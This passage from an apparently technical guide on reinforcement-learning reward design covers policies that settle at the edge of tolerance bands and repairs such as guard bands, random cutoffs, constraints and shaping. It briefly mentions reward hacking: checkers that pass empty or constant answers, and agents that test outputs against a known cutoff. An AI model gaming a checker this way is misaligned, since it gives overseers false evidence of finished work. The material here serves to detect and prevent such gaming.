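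The second policy is more precise than the first, but its results center on the wrong value. If the policy takes the target as an input, lowering that input by 0.73 might correct this without retraining. The first policy would need less noise.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for any reward with a single cutoff. Once an output clears the cutoff, improving it further earns no more reward, so the model can do well at that cutoff and badly at stricter ones.

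A policy can score low at a tighter tolerance and still be working as intended. The data-centre policy in *ADAPT* should let temperatures drift towards an edge of the band when that saves energy, so it would fail a test that halves the band's width.

### Varying the secondary cost

If a secondary penalty holds a policy near the edge of the band, changing the penalty should move the policy. The effect of a small change is hard to detect because the best mean outcome depends only weakly on the size of the penalty. Removing the penalty can be inconclusive because the policy may then stop almost anywhere in the flat region. Reversing it is a clearer test. In the running example, replacing the penalty with a bonus of 0.1 per unit of movement shifts the best mean from 0.73 to −0.73, at the other end of the band.

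Reversing the direction of a secondary cost is especially useful with group-relative advantages, which largely cancel the cost's size but not its direction. Total scores aren't comparable between runs with different costs, so the designer should compare outcomes instead.

Ziadi and colleagues report that, in their simulated houses, the policy explored more aggressively near the comfort limits as they gave energy more weight. They gave energy a weight of only 1% in the version whose safety they wanted to certify. This supports the idea that the energy term draws the policy towards the edge of the band, although they don't report where temperatures settled for each weight.

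### Adding disturbances

The last two rows of the rescoring table show why the designer should shift outcomes in both directions. A policy centred in the band scores slightly lower after either shift, while a policy near the upper edge fails often when outcomes shift up and improves when they shift down. Random noise alone would show that the policy near the edge has a small margin, but not on which side.

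Sensor errors need their own test because the policy reacts to them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies that maximise a reward while keeping a separate measure of violations below a limit. They found that some of the most damaging sensor errors raise the reward. In the running example, a sensor that reads 0.1 too low makes the policy stop at 0.83. The movement penalty falls, so a designer who watched only that penalty would think the policy had improved, but misses rise from 0.3% to about 4%.

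For a code checker, the disturbances are unusual inputs. *KernelBenchX* (2026) repeats its tests with about one input value in a thousand multiplied by 50. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) criticises KernelBench for not varying the shape of its inputs or their layout in memory. It tested kernels on further cases, which a language model wrote and people checked, and concluded that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

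### Stating and limiting the secondary objective

The simplest repair is to state how much the secondary penalty is worth relative to the main goal. *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins* (2017) uses a hard band of 24 ± 1 °C and subtracts energy use, in watts, divided by 30,000. The paper explains that a 1% improvement in comfort is worth 300 W, which a car designer can agree or disagree with. This doesn't stop the system from settling at the edge of the band, since only energy use affects the reward between 23 and 25 °C. But the designer can predict this and, if the middle of the band matters, add a slope inside the band that is steeper than the energy penalty.

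The designer can also give the secondary penalty its own tolerance band. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a flying robot has to hook an object, and a penalty on abrupt changes in its actions applies only above a threshold. The policy completed the task with penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0, even though the whole hooking reward had a weight of only 0.6. Without the threshold, it succeeded only at 0.02. Once the actions are smooth enough, the penalty is zero and no longer conflicts with the task reward.

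In the running example, penalizing only movement beyond 3 units would have the same effect. The policy could reach the target without losing any reward, so it would gain nothing by stopping early. It would still gain little by moving much further into the band once its outcomes rarely fell outside it.

### Training with a guard band

A guard band is a safety strip just inside a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how product inspectors use one. If a measurement lies exactly on the limit, the true value has about a 50% chance of being outside. To reduce this risk, the inspector can accept an item only if its measurement is inside the limit by at least w, the width of the guard band. If w is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement and the errors are normally distributed, an accepted item has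 at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit. However, the inspector will also reject more good items.

A designer can do the same by training on a narrower band than the application requires. Suppose the real limits in the running example are −1 and +1, and the reward uses −0.8 and +0.8. With s = 0.1, the best mean moves from 0.73 to 0.53, and the share of outcomes outside the real limits falls from 0.33% to about 1 in 850,000. If the noise later rises to 0.5, 83% of outcomes stay within the real limits instead of 71%. The extra movement lowers the score by only 0.02 points.

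The policy still settles near an edge, but the real limit is now further away. A guard band works only when the uncertainty is small compared with the tolerance band. With an uncertainty of 0.5, a guard band twice that size would extend from each edge to the target, leaving nothing to reward. A narrower band is also harder for the policy to find, so it may need to train with a wider one first.

Sometimes wrongly rejecting a good outcome is the more serious error. In the guide's example, police using a speed radar with a 2% uncertainty need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h. A designer might likewise widen a band if the checker often fails good answers.

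### Drawing the cutoff at random

Another repair is to draw a new cutoff each time the checker scores an outcome. Suppose the cutoff in the running example is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. An error of 0.8 then passes whenever the cutoff is between 0.8 and 1.5, which has a probability of 0.7. The average reward for an error e is

- 1 if |e| ≤ 0.5
- 1.5 − |e| if 0.5 < |e| ≤ 1.5
- 0 if |e| > 1.5

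Averaging thus turns a hard edge into a slope. With s = 0.1, the best mean outcome moves from 0.73 to 0.37. It moves no further because the reward is still flat for errors below 0.5. If the cutoff were drawn from 0 to 1, the average reward would be 1 − |e| throughout the band, and the best mean outcome would be about 0.01.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues use a general version of this fact, which is that the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 equals the policy's pass rate averaged over all possible cutoffs. A random cutoff therefore gives the same average incentive as partial credit but with more noise, so it is mainly useful when the checker can only return pass or fail.

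With group-relative advantages, all answers to a prompt should share one cutoff, so that a worse answer never passes while a better one fails. If each answer had its own cutoff, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, then 7% of the time an answer with an error of 0.8 would pass while one with an error of 0.6 failed.

Research on people who game a test uses random cutoffs for a different purpose. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers applicants with scores from 1 to 100, of whom those at 50 or above are qualified. Getting in is worth 1 to an applicant, and the effort of gaining each extra point subtracts a third. A fixed cutoff of 52 accepts exactly the qualified applicants, but those at 50 and 51 have to work to raise their scores. If the chance of acceptance rose by no more than a third per point, nobody would gain by changing their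 score.

Braverman and Garg want the slope below the cost of moving, because a higher test score doesn't make an applicant more qualified. A designer who wants a temperature closer to its target needs the slope above the secondary cost, because that movement is a real improvement. Randomising the cutoff with the wrong slope could therefore make either problem worse.

They also point out that a random rule is unstable. Once nobody games the test, the judge can classify more accurately with a fixed cutoff, so the random rule works only if the judge can commit to it. This is less of a problem in training, where the designer writes the rule into the program in advance.

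Choosing at random between different checks may help against empty passes. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, show that the best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a special case of a random one. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules for which no single way of gaming is best against both. But if the designer can run both checks every time, an output that can pass only one of them will always fail.

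### Using a constraint with an adjustable penalty

A designer can also treat the band as a constraint and minimise the secondary objective while keeping the miss rate below a limit. A common method multiplies violations by an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises the weight when the miss rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below.

In the running example with s = 0.1, a limit of 1% misses puts the mean outcome at 0.77, and a limit of 0.1% puts it at 0.69. Fixed penalties of about 0.4 and 3 points per miss would give the same results, but a designer would struggle to guess those numbers. The constraint also keeps the miss rate the same if the secondary cost changes, whereas doubling that cost under a fixed reward would move the policy towards the edge of the band.

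A constraint doesn't prevent edge settling. Liu and colleagues prove that when some policy outside the limit would get more reward, the best permitted policy reaches the limit exactly. If it had room to spare, the agent could follow the higher-reward policy on a small random share of attempts, which would raise the average reward and still respect the limit. The original policy would therefore not have been the best. Liu and colleagues conclude that optimal policies are vulnerable to small disturbances, so a constraint works better with a guard band.

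Since the limit applies only to an average, the designer should also check the miss rate separately for each kind of condition.

### Why potential-based shaping can't break a tie

Shaping means adding extra rewards to help a policy learn. In potential-based shaping, the designer chooses a potential Φ for every state, with higher values nearer the goal, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the policy moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

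The proof adds up the extra rewards along any path. The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the discounted −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so policies that tied before still tie.

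In the heated house with no energy penalty, 20 and 23 °C earn the same reward. If the potential is minus the distance from 23 °C and γ is 0.99, a policy that starts at 20 °C and goes straight to 23 °C gets 3 extra points at once and none afterwards. A policy that stays at 20 °C gets 0.99 × (−3) + 3 = 0.03 extra points on every step, which also add up to 3 after discounting.

Shaping can still help outside a hard band, because it gives a policy far from the band a direction to move in. It may also affect which of several tied policies training finds, but it doesn't make any of them better than the others. To break a tie, the designer has to change which policies are optimal, and a slope inside the band does this explicitly.

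Some rewards that look like potential-based shaping do break ties. If the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the result equals potential-based shaping plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In the house, this extra term creates a slope of 0.01 points per degree inside the band, far too small to outweigh a heating penalty of 0.2. Ending episodes after a fixed number of steps has a similar effect, because the remaining term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards finishing near the goal. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this term.

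Other shaping rewards can go badly wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles.

### Matching repairs to symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros, a constant or an empty answer passes | The band is too wide for the size of the answers, or the checker doesn't test whether the work was done | Scale-invariant checks, a narrower band or a direct check of the work |
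| Outcomes gather near one edge and move to the other when the secondary cost is reversed | Edge settling | An inner slope steeper than the cost, or a threshold below which the cost is zero |
| Outcomes stop just inside whichever edge they entered by | The learning signal fades inside the band | An inner slope, or a second training stage with a tighter band |
| Outcomes almost never reach the band | The reward is flat where the policy starts | A wider first stage, or potential-based shaping |
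| The pass rate drops sharply when outcomes shift one way | The margin suits only the noise in training | A guard band, or larger disturbances in training |
| The miss rate changes whenever energy prices do | A fixed penalty for misses | A constraint with an adjustable penalty |
| The density of outcomes jumps at the cutoff | Something selects outcomes that pass, or answers are round numbers | Final scoring with a cutoff the agent can't test against, after checking for round numbers |
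| The reward rises while the finer measure falls | The score no longer tracks the goal | A cap, or a different score |
| Few outcomes pass at half the width, but smaller errors have no value | The policy is using the tolerance as intended | None, apart from a guard band if misses are serious |
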